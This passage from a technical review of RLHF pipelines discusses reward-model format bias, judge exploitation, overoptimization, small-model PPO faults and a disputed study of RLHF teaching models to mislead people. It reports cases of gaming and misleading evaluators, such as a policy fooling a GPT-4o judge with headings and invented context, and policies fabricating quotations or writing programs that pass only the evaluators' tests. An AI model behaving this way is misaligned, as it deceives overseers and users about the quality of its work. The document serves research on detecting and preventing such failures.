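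Policies can also overfit to the wording of their queries. *PromptRL* (2026) tested image generators on their usual queries and on paraphrases with the same meaning. The pretrained model did as well or better on the paraphrases. On a test of whether images match their descriptions, a version trained with a method related to GRPO dropped from 0.92 on the usual queries to 0.81 on the paraphrases.

Training on a single template does not always have this effect. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), 12 models learned from queries in a single template to draw random numbers from a specified distribution. The improvement persisted under every rewording, including one that added an irrelevant remark about the weather and one in JSON. The smallest Qwen models were the most sensitive to rewording. One with 1.7 billion parameters had an error of 1.10 on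 the JSON version, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 on the others. The distribution parameters varied across the training queries, and the targets depended on them, so the models could not succeed by responding to the template alone. Making the targets depend on the content of the query may matter more than the number of templates.

### How bold text and lists earn reward

Formatting can also earn reward because the preference labels favour it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 comparisons from a French site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. Answers with more bold text might still have been better in ways the analysis did not capture.

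*Judging the Judges* (2026) compares markdown and plain prose versions of the same content. On 30 such pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, which is hard to distinguish from indifference in so small a sample. Four of five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. A small team that uses an AI model to label its data may therefore get labels that favor formatting much more than people do.

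A reward model needs very few examples to learn a preference for formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed all texts with bold type or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs. They then added a few pairs that contained the same text with and without the formatting, with the formatted version labeled as preferred. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind. The table shows how often the model scored the formatted version higher.

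| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% at most about 100. The experiment made the shortcut easy to learn, because the added pairs differed only in formatting and the filtering had removed any counterexamples. The shortcut would probably be harder to learn from ordinary data. But a team that creates rejected texts by stripping the markdown from good answers would produce exactly these pairs, and in far greater numbers.

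Zhang and colleagues next trained policies on the biased rewards. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used bold text and lists often. Training it with DPO on its own answers, ranked by a reward model, made it use them more, even when that reward model had been trained without biased pairs. They then started from a model that used less formatting and compared algorithms with the same number of calls to the reward model. PPO and iterative DPO, which both score new answers as the policy changes, increased formatting more than a single round of DPO did. In those methods, each increase in bold text carries over into the next batch of answers, where it is rewarded again.

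Deleting the formatted texts is a poor remedy. It removed 57% of the pairs in ordinary UltraFeedback data and lowered the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs from 98.3% to 92.2%. Zhang and colleagues did better with two output heads, one for quality and one for formatting. The sum of the two scores is trained to match the labels, while an extra loss term pushes the correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items towards zero. The quality head then scored bold text higher 50.5% of the time and lists higher 53.0% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reuses the same biased pairs and also brings both rates close to 50%.

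The correlation is hard to estimate when a feature is rare, as bold text is in many datasets. If a feature appears in 2% of texts, a batch of 16 texts will have no examples of it about 72% of the time. Zhang and colleagues handled this by grouping the pairs that contain the feature and skipping the extra term for batches without it. A small pipeline with small batches would need the same precaution.

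### A judge misled by headings

An AI judge can replace the reward model entirely, and a policy can exploit it in the same way. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a case found by accident among 16 GRPO runs, which combined four base models with four reward mixtures. One run trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with the correct one. GPT-4o also graded the models on SimpleQA, a different set of factual questions not used in training. In this run, accuracy on SimpleQA, as graded by GPT-4o, stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then rose to about 95% within a few hundred steps. This did not happen in any of the other runs.

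The model had not learned the answers. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The figures for the untrained model were 5.3% and 8.0%. Five repeat gradings averaged 33.1% with a standard deviation below 1 point, so chance in the judging did not cause the false marks. Su does not explain why the judged accuracy on this sample was so far below the 95% on the training curve.

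The layout had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of the model's answers had markdown headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. More than half had a section labelled "Key context", often with invented contents. To test whether the layout was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to the models' existing answers without changing their content, and then graded them again.

| Model | Questions | Before | After reformatting |
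|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% |
| Trained on a mixture of rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Trained on a mixture of rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% |

Reformatting raised the scores of the ordinary models by 7 to 13 points. Su argues that the exploiting model gained little because its layout already suited the judge. The HotpotQA result fits that explanation, but on SimpleQA the model gained 10 points, almost as much as the others. When a different model did the reformatting, the exploiting model's scores fell on both sets, which supports Su's explanation more strongly. However, GPT-4o can answer many of the questions unaided, so some of the gain could come from facts it added while reformatting.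 Su does not report whether the reformatted texts contained the reference answer more often than the originals.

GPT-4o was also the only judge in *Judging the Judges* with almost no preference for markdown. In that test it chose between two versions of the same text, while in Su's runs it graded single answers using long instructions and worked examples. A judge that passes a test for format bias in one task may therefore still have the bias in another. A test is most useful if it gives the judge the exact instructions it will use to assign rewards.

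Su later switched to a five-line instruction that asks only whether the answer means the same as the correct one, and has not seen the problem again in many further runs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because 15 of the 16 original runs were also normal. Comparing the judge's verdicts with a simple search for the reference answer takes almost no effort, and in this case it exposed the problem immediately.

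### Rewarding the format alone

Many pipelines reward a format on purpose, so that a program can find the final answer. A small 2026 experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 school maths problems. The query included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer between two tags. One run rewarded only the tags, one rewarded only accuracy, and one rewarded both, with a weight of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for the tags.

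| Reward | Use of the tags, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

When only the tags were rewarded, the model was using them 97% of the time by step 20, and its accuracy had already fallen to 0.060. The reward did not penalize correct answers, but it no longer rewarded reasoning, and a long solution risked reaching the 512-token limit before the closing tag. The combined reward improved both tag use and accuracy, so a format reward is not harmful in itself. Each result comes from one run on a tiny model, so the small accuracy gains are uncertain, but a fall from 0.228 to 0.025 is too large to attribute to noise.

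A model can adopt a layout within a few updates but gets better at arithmetic slowly, so a reward that favors both will usually produce the layout first. A rise in reward early in a run may therefore reflect only the change in layout.

### Removing one bias can feed another

When a team subtracts a feature from the reward because its policy is exploiting it, the policy may exploit something else instead, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The table compares results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty, averaged over four random seeds.

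| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens reduces the penalty by 2.7 points. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to score the resulting confidence well. But confidence rose much less than accuracy fell, and part of the loss in accuracy may come directly from the pressure to be brief. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a team that tracked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have considered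 the correction a success.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of public reward models showed an earlier sign of the same pattern. One of the models, OffsetBias, is another reward model that was trained further to remove several known biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias elsewhere. This holds even if the true quality of every answer is known, because the outcome depends on what the policy writes after training. They cite a related result from Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which safety training on chat-style queries produced good behaviour on chat-style tests, but misaligned behaviour persisted when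 the model worked as an agent.

Pooling scores across queries can also hide a failure, because it mixes score offsets between queries with the differences between answers to the same query, which a policy can exploit. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing the correlation between reward and length. Across all queries, the method cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same query, the four strongest reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction.

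None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend running a short round of GRPO or best-of-n selection with the corrected reward, starting from at least two different policies, and measuring the answers' correctness, length, confidence and flattery. This is feasible in a small pipeline, since their own runs took 600 steps on a 3-billion-parameter model. Tests of a formatting correction should also measure the use of headings, bold text and lists, and how often the policy uses the format requested in the query.

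## What changes when the models are very small

Many practitioners consider PPO too unstable for models below about 500 million parameters and use DPO or supervised fine-tuning instead. Haque and colleagues attribute this instability to three causes: adapters that never train, probability ratios that overflow, and extreme rewards that ruin the policy. Most of these problems have less to do with model size than their account suggests. Size matters more for how much a reward model can learn and how far a policy can safely train on its scores.

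### Fifteen runs below 500 million parameters

The team used three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and two SmolLM2 models, with 135 and 360 million. Each model went through the whole pipeline on three text collections: TinyStories (simple children's stories), CNN/DailyMail (news) and Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles). All fifteen runs had the same settings except for adapter size. Supervised fine-tuning used 10,000 examples per collection. PPO then ran for 250 steps of 32 answers each, a total of 8,000, compared with a million in each run of *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

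The team built the preference pairs without labelling any preferences. The preferred text was always an original passage. To make the rejected text, they cut the passage off halfway in a third of the pairs, usually mid-clause, shuffled its sentences in another third, and replaced it with a passage from a different example in the rest. A high score from a reward model trained on these pairs therefore means roughly that a text is complete, in order and on topic.

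### Adapters that never train

With LoRA, the model uses the weights W₀ + cBA, where W₀ is a frozen matrix, A and B are small trainable matrices, and c is a fixed scale. Supervised fine-tuning trains A and B, which form the adapter that the PPO script then loads. In some setups the loaded adapter is also frozen, so the policy has no trainable weights. The policy still generates answers, the reward model still scores them, and the script still computes a loss. The logged reward also changes slightly because each batch contains different queries.

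A likely cause is a default setting in Hugging Face's PEFT library. According to the *PEFT documentation*, the library loads a saved adapter for inference only, unless the user sets the `is_trainable` option. The default is the same for models of any size, but small teams may run into it more often because they use LoRA more and write more of their own scripts. According to the *Transformers documentation*, the standard Trainer restores the correct setting when it resumes from a checkpoint, but a script that passes an adapter from one stage to the next may not.

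Haque and colleagues avoid the problem by merging the old adapter into the base weights, saving W₀ + cBA as ordinary weights, and attaching a new adapter whose product BA starts at zero. The policy then begins as an exact copy of the supervised model, and the merged weights without the new adapter serve as the reference model. They say that at larger scales, switching the old adapter's gradients back on is enough. There is no apparent reason in the mechanism for this to fail in a small model, provided the script also keeps a correct reference model.

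### Rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic

The second fault concerns the bfloat16 format. PPO computes a probability ratio by exponentiating the difference between two log-probabilities. Haque and colleagues report that in models below 200 million parameters, this ratio can exceed a million within the first few steps. They attribute this to the format's seven-bit mantissa, which loses precision when subtracting nearly equal numbers.

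Rounding the log-probabilities can't produce an error that large for a single token. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so rounding two log-probabilities changes their difference by at most 0.0625 and the ratio by about 6%. A ratio of a million requires a difference of 13.8, which rounding could create only if the script summed the log-probabilities of a whole answer and the total ran into the thousands. The overflow therefore probably began elsewhere, for example in errors inside the network or a faulty setup. Haque and colleagues also write the ratio with the supervised model in the denominator, whereas standard PPO uses the policy that wrote the batch. If their code also uses the supervised model, the ratio no longer returns to 1 with each new batch. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is also known to cause wrong ratios,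 and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* disables it for that reason.

Their remedy is to run the whole PPO loop in 32-bit precision and to skip any mini-batch whose average ratio exceeds 5. This is good advice whatever the cause, and 32-bit precision takes little memory at this scale. The weights of four 70-million-parameter models take up about 1.1 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, compared with 128 gigabytes for four 8-billion-parameter models.

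Larger models have trouble with bfloat16 as well. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied pipelines that generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs round differently, so the policy that generates the answers differs slightly from the one being trained. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should come close to 100%. With bfloat16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With fp16, a 16-bit format with ten mantissa bits, training reached about 99%. In other bfloat16 runs, LoRA training collapsed after about 600 steps, a 3-billion-parameter model became unstable after about 150, and a 14-billion-parameter model learned more slowly than it did in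 fp16.

Rounding can also keep a policy nearly unchanged even when its weights are trainable. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, examined the common practice of keeping 32-bit weights for training and a bfloat16 copy for generating answers. Near 0.02, adjacent bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of that size needs about 60 updates in the same direction before its copy changes. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, fewer than 1 in 200 of the copied weights changed at each step, and the copy lagged the 32-bit weights by 50 to 150 steps. In a 250-step run, that lag could be more than half of the training.

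Gao and Gao's fix rounds each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, and computes the loss on the same rounded copy that generated the answers. On logic puzzles, it raised accuracy by 10.2 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.7 at 1.7 billion and 0.4 at 4 billion. They attribute the large gain at 0.6 billion to weights that are larger relative to the updates, which would be an effect of model size. But the 4-billion-parameter model already scored 98.8% without the fix, so it had almost no room to improve. Each figure also comes from a single seed.

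### Extreme rewards

The third fault occurs when a few answers receive extreme rewards. Their advantages dominate the update and push the policy towards texts to which the reference model assigns very low probability. Haque and colleagues whiten the rewards in each batch and clip them at three standard deviations. They also save the trainable weights before every step and restore them if any weight becomes infinite or undefined. This check catches numerical failure, but it would miss a policy that has learned to write rewarded nonsense, because that policy's weights are still finite.

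In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, whitening made the summaries shorter, and they won fewer comparisons, although they did about as well as others of the same length.

If the team's description is accurate, the KL penalty gave little protection. They adjusted β to aim for an average divergence of 6 nats per token. At that level, a typical token in the policy's answers would be about 400 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model, so the controller would keep lowering β long after the text had stopped resembling the reference model's. The code may instead apply the target of 6 nats to the whole answer, which would be far stricter.

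The only ablation used Pythia-70M on TinyStories. With the frozen adapter, the reward did not change. With the adapter unfrozen by hand and no reference model, the run failed in its first mini-batch. With every remedy in place, the run finished all 250 steps, but its reward fell by 0.075 points overall. The comparison supports merging the adapter, but it does not separate the effect of 32-bit precision from that of the missing reference model. None of the three versions tests whitening, clipping or rollback on its own. The evidence for the third fault is also weak, because none of the runs collapsed due to extreme rewards.

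### What the fifteen runs gained

Each cell in the table gives the supervised model's perplexity, followed by the change in average reward after PPO. An asterisk marks a change statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Model | TinyStories | CNN/DailyMail | Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 51.4, −0.08 | 70.3, −0.19 | 115.1, −0.06 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.5, +0.24 | 29.4, −0.20 | 53.5, +0.04 |
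| Pythia-410M | 6.5, +1.36* | 16.2, −0.26 | 25.4, −1.04* |
| SmolLM2-135M | 7.0, +0.23 | 18.8, −0.19 | 24.4, +0.02 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 5.3, +0.72* | 12.7, 0.00 | 16.7, +0.27* |

Three runs improved, one got worse, and eleven showed no clear change. Even if PPO had no effect, fifteen tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about half the time. SmolLM2-360M's gain on Wikitext, with a p-value of about 0.02, could be one. The other three significant changes are too large to be false positives.

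All of these scores come from the reward model used to train the policy, so a gain shows that PPO raised the reward it was optimizing, but the text may not have improved. On Wikitext, SmolLM2-360M's answers scored higher after PPO, but their ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap with the reference texts, fell from 0.206 to 0.141. The paper also says that its models outperformed instruction-tuned ones, again judged by its own reward models. Against the official instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models, the PPO versions scored higher in three of six comparisons.

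The win rates do not count wins. Haque and colleagues computed each one as

Φ( Δ / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the change in average reward, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores before and after PPO. For Pythia-410M on TinyStories this gives 59.9%. The standard deviations include the offsets between queries, which would cancel in a direct comparison of two answers to the same query. The formula therefore probably pulls the win rates towards 50%. The same offsets widen the confidence intervals, so a test that paired the answers by query might have found more than four clear changes.

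### The rule about perplexity

Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO helps a small model only if the supervised model is already fluent, with a perplexity below 20, and the reward model can distinguish good text from bad. They reason that a fluent model's answers resemble the texts the reward model was trained on, while garbled answers get scores that are mostly noise.

All five gains above 0.2 points came from runs below the perplexity threshold of 20, but only three of those gains were significant. Three other runs below the threshold gained nothing. All three used CNN/DailyMail, where no model improved, though perplexities ranged from 12.7 to 70.3. On TinyStories, four of the five models gained more than 0.2 points. TinyStories also produced the lowest perplexities, so the rule may partly reflect how easy the texts are. The second condition could explain the failures on news articles,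 but it has no numerical cutoff, so any failure could be attributed to it.

The threshold has other weaknesses. The team chose it after seeing these fifteen results and did not test it on new runs. Pythia and SmolLM2 tokenize text differently, so their perplexities are not strictly comparable. The paper is also inconsistent about whether it measured perplexity on generated text or reference text. This matters because a model that repeats itself can get a low perplexity on its own output. Each run also has its own reward scale. A gain of 0.24 is a tenth of a standard deviation for Pythia-160M on TinyStories, while a gain of 0.27 is a fifth of one for SmolLM2-360M on Wikitext.

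The results support treating fluency separately from parameter count. SmolLM2-135M had about the same perplexity as Pythia-410M on TinyStories and Wikitext, with a third of the parameters. Despite this similar fluency, Pythia-410M had both the largest gain and the largest loss in the study, while SmolLM2-135M barely changed. None of the seven runs with perplexity above 20 gained more than 0.05 points, so the rule is a sensible warning against running PPO on a very weak model, but it is a poor guide to when PPO will work.

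### Smaller reward models and smaller datasets

Reward-model size has a clearer effect. The classic experiment comes from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for human judgement. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy on a small model's scores and tracked the large model's opinion of the answers. This "gold" score rose at first and later fell. In the reinforcement learning runs it followed

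R = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b × d.

Larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4. With b = 0.4, it peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is 20. A policy trained on a small reward model therefore reaches a lower peak gold score and must stop at a lower divergence. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training was similarly less stable with the 7-billion-parameter reward model than with the 72-billion-parameter one.

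*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports four PPO runs with 1-billion-parameter models, two of which reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 85 lowers the total reward by 4.25 points. Both runs still achieved a higher total reward than the other two, so the reward model must have scored their answers very highly. GPT-3.5 preferred those answers to human summaries less than 20% of the time. Many of the answers were words run together without spaces.

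The reward model's accuracy on the validation pairs did little to predict the failures at 1 billion parameters. It was 62.8% at that size, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. Agreement with GPT-3.5 differed much more, at about 40%, 73% and 77%. Because the study scaled the policy and the reward model together, either could have caused the failures at 1 billion.

Small datasets limit a reward model too. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, but a single pass over four times as much data did. Haque and colleagues do not say how many comparisons they used, so their weaker runs may have had too few.

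More recent work suggests that adding data keeps helping, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in the judge's score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. One smooth curve fitted the whole range, so the threshold of 2,000 was probably specific to the older setup.

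Aouad and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of M. Beyond the divergence that the comparisons can support, moving further from the reference model brings no benefit. In their experiments, they chose or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than choosing the best of several answers, so the formula is not a reliable way to choose a PPO setting directly.

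When a team can collect only a few thousand pairs, variety in the questions matters more than the number of answers to each. *Does RLHF Scale?* trained reward models on up to 11,000 maths questions with up to 40 answers each. For a given amount of data, more questions with fewer answers each worked better than the reverse.

### Smaller policies

A small policy isn't necessarily a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from the same reward model, probably because its answers were better to begin with. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores, which measures how far a policy exploits the reward model, was also nearly the same. *Does RLHF Scale?* also found smaller gains for larger policies. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on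 reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

Pythia-70M, which gained nothing on any collection, does not fit this trend. A very weak policy has plenty of room to improve but may write too few good answers for PPO to reinforce. The benefit of RLHF could therefore peak at some intermediate size, but the studies differ too much in tasks, data and reward models to show where.

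Small policies may also depend more on shortcuts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers DPO and related methods, reports that models with less capacity rely more on simple features such as length. Training with a tight KL limit had a similar effect, so parameter count is only one way to restrict what a policy can learn.

### Variation between seeds

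Haque and colleagues ran each combination once, so their confidence intervals measure how rewards vary across 200 queries but not how results vary between runs. At 1 billion parameters, another run might end differently. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter reward models varied by only about 0.2 points across four seeds, yet two of the four policies failed completely.

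The study reports such failures only at its smallest size, which suggests that size is the cause, but twelve runs are too few to be sure. If two failures were distributed at random among the twelve runs, both would be in the 1-billion-parameter group one time in eleven.

Larger models can be much steadier. *QLPO* (2026) trained models with GRPO on three seeds each and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. The standard deviation was 0.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.5 at 7 billion. Answer length varied far more, by about 12% of its average in both models, so runs with similar accuracy can still differ in other ways. Averaging over benchmarks also removes some of the variation. On a single maths benchmark, Gao and Gao found a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across three seeds of a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

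Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same result. Gao and Gao ran their rounding fix twice with the same seed on a set of logic puzzles. One run ended above 60% accuracy. The other stayed between 53% and 63% for 130 steps, then fell to 34% in the last 15.

A fault that ruins half of all runs has a 50% chance of going unnoticed if a team trains with one seed, but about a 6% chance with four. Running all of Haque and colleagues' experiments with four seeds would have taken only about 64 GPU-hours.

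## A disputed finding traced to pipeline faults, and how to test for them

When a faulty run trains smoothly instead of collapsing, its results can be mistaken for a discovery about RLHF. This may have happened with one widely noticed result. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the paper in ICLR Blogposts and found that in one of its two tasks, the policy received only the opening of each story it answered questions about, and the reward model received none of the story.

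### The original claim

The first task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with stories of about 5,000 tokens. A policy built on Llama-2-7B had to choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A policy built on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

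Wen and colleagues trained these policies with PPO and three kinds of reward. For the stories, they used a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and a general one trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. For programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

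People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written them. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the full story. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. A false positive is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted, and the table counts these only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

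| Setting | Change in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. The trained policies invented statistics and quotations that readers found convincing. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the dataset's own tests. The programming result comes from only ten evaluators, nine of whom made more errors after RLHF (p = 0.049).

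Earlier studies of misleading models used prompts, data or rewards designed to produce the behaviour. Wen and colleagues presented their study as the first to find it arising unintentionally in a standard pipeline. Their claim therefore depends as much on whether the pipeline was standard as on the measured results.

### What the models could not see

Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the original code and the general reward model, and again saw reward rise and accuracy fall slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The supervised checkpoint released with the original code already answered B 88.5% of the time, which Wen's team had not known.

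The code cut each story off at 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full story, the cut story, the question and both answers. They asked it which answer was correct and whether the cut story was enough to establish that unambiguously. GPT-4o judged the cut story insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It was a reasonable judge, since it chose the correct answer from the full story more than 90% of the time. However, a cut story can still offer useful hints even when it doesn't settle the question.

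If a policy answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be

0.136 + 0.864 × 0.5 = 0.568

or about 57%. The original policy started near 52%, so truthful reading could have gained it only about 5 points.

During PPO, both reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check its quotations, so they did not penalize the policy for inventing them.

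This also suggests why the answers collapsed to a single letter. If the reward hardly depends on which letter is correct, nothing keeps the two in balance, and sampling noise or a slight bias in the reward model could push the policy toward either one. A bonus for one answer format, as in the earlier discussion of query offsets, can't be the reason, because every query asked for A or B. Chandna and colleagues also attribute the collapse to the missing information, but they did not test how it happened.

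As a control, Wen's team had trained policies directly on true correctness. Accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people much less, which shows that the PPO code could learn from a good reward. But the control bypassed the reward models, so it could not reveal what those models were missing.

The programming task had milder faults. The code limited problem descriptions and programs to 384 tokens each, which cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs encouraged dense ones, which are harder for people to check. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they did not rerun the training, so the programming result is less doubtful than the story result.

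### Restoring the story

In their corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave both the policy and the reward model the full text of each story. Llama 2's context window holds at most 4,096 tokens, which is less than an average story, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original policy chose first and argued afterwards. They rewrote the reward model's instructions to describe a checker that marks each quotation as genuine or not.

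| Run | Story available to the models | Policy and instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Opening for the policy, none for the reward model | Llama 2, answer first | About 52% → 50% |
| Ablation | Opening for the policy, none for the reward model | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Stayed close to chance |
| Corrected | All of it for both | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | 49% → 72% |

The training curve for the corrected run shows a larger rise, from 36% to 70%. The starting score is below chance for two options, probably because unfinished answers count as wrong. Early in training, many answers reached the length limit before stating a choice, so part of the rise came from the model learning to finish its answers.

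Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of access to the story, at least for the new model and instructions. The difference was about 20 points, far too large to be chance on a dataset of this size, although Chandna and colleagues had the budget for only a few runs. The comparison does not separate the effect of giving the story to the policy from that of giving it to the reward model. A policy with the story in its input may improve even if the reward model is poor, and a reward model with access to the story can't supply the policy with facts missing from the policy's own input.

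The first two rows differ in the model and the instructions. In the ablation, the reward hacking was gone even though the story was still missing, which complicates the critics' claim that the missing story was entirely responsible. Something about Llama 3.1 or the new instructions was enough to stop accuracy from falling. One possible explanation is the quotation checker. If it was still running, the reward model could detect an invented quotation without having the story.

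The definition of reward hacking also matters. Chandna and colleagues count a run as hacking only if reward rises and accuracy falls, whereas Wen's claim requires only that people approve more answers while accuracy stays the same. Chandna and colleagues would therefore not count a policy as hacking if its reward rose while its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it could still be learning to mislead. Only a human study could settle this, and the re-examination did not include one. It also did not test the task-specific reward model.

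### The authors' reply

The original authors replied in the LessWrong version, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They say the flawed reward models were deliberate. People with limited time can't check a long article either, they argue, so withholding the story imitated realistic supervision. They also say they didn't prompt or fine-tune the models to deceive anyone, or reward them for doing so. They add that truncation is common in popular training libraries, and that many companies lack the compute to avoid it.

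The argument about supervision has some merit, since a reader at 250 words a minute gets through about a fifth of a QuALITY story in three minutes. But that reader can still look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The authors also cite earlier experiments in which judges had no access to the story, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

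The reply is weaker on the policy's own input, because imitating a hurried judge is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer. The paper also did not make these choices clear. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it. A reader could not have worked out from this list what each model received.

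Short token limits are still in use. The PPO run in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* allowed 512 tokens for the query and 256 for the answer. These limits may be harmless for short dialogues, but they would cut off most of a QuALITY story.

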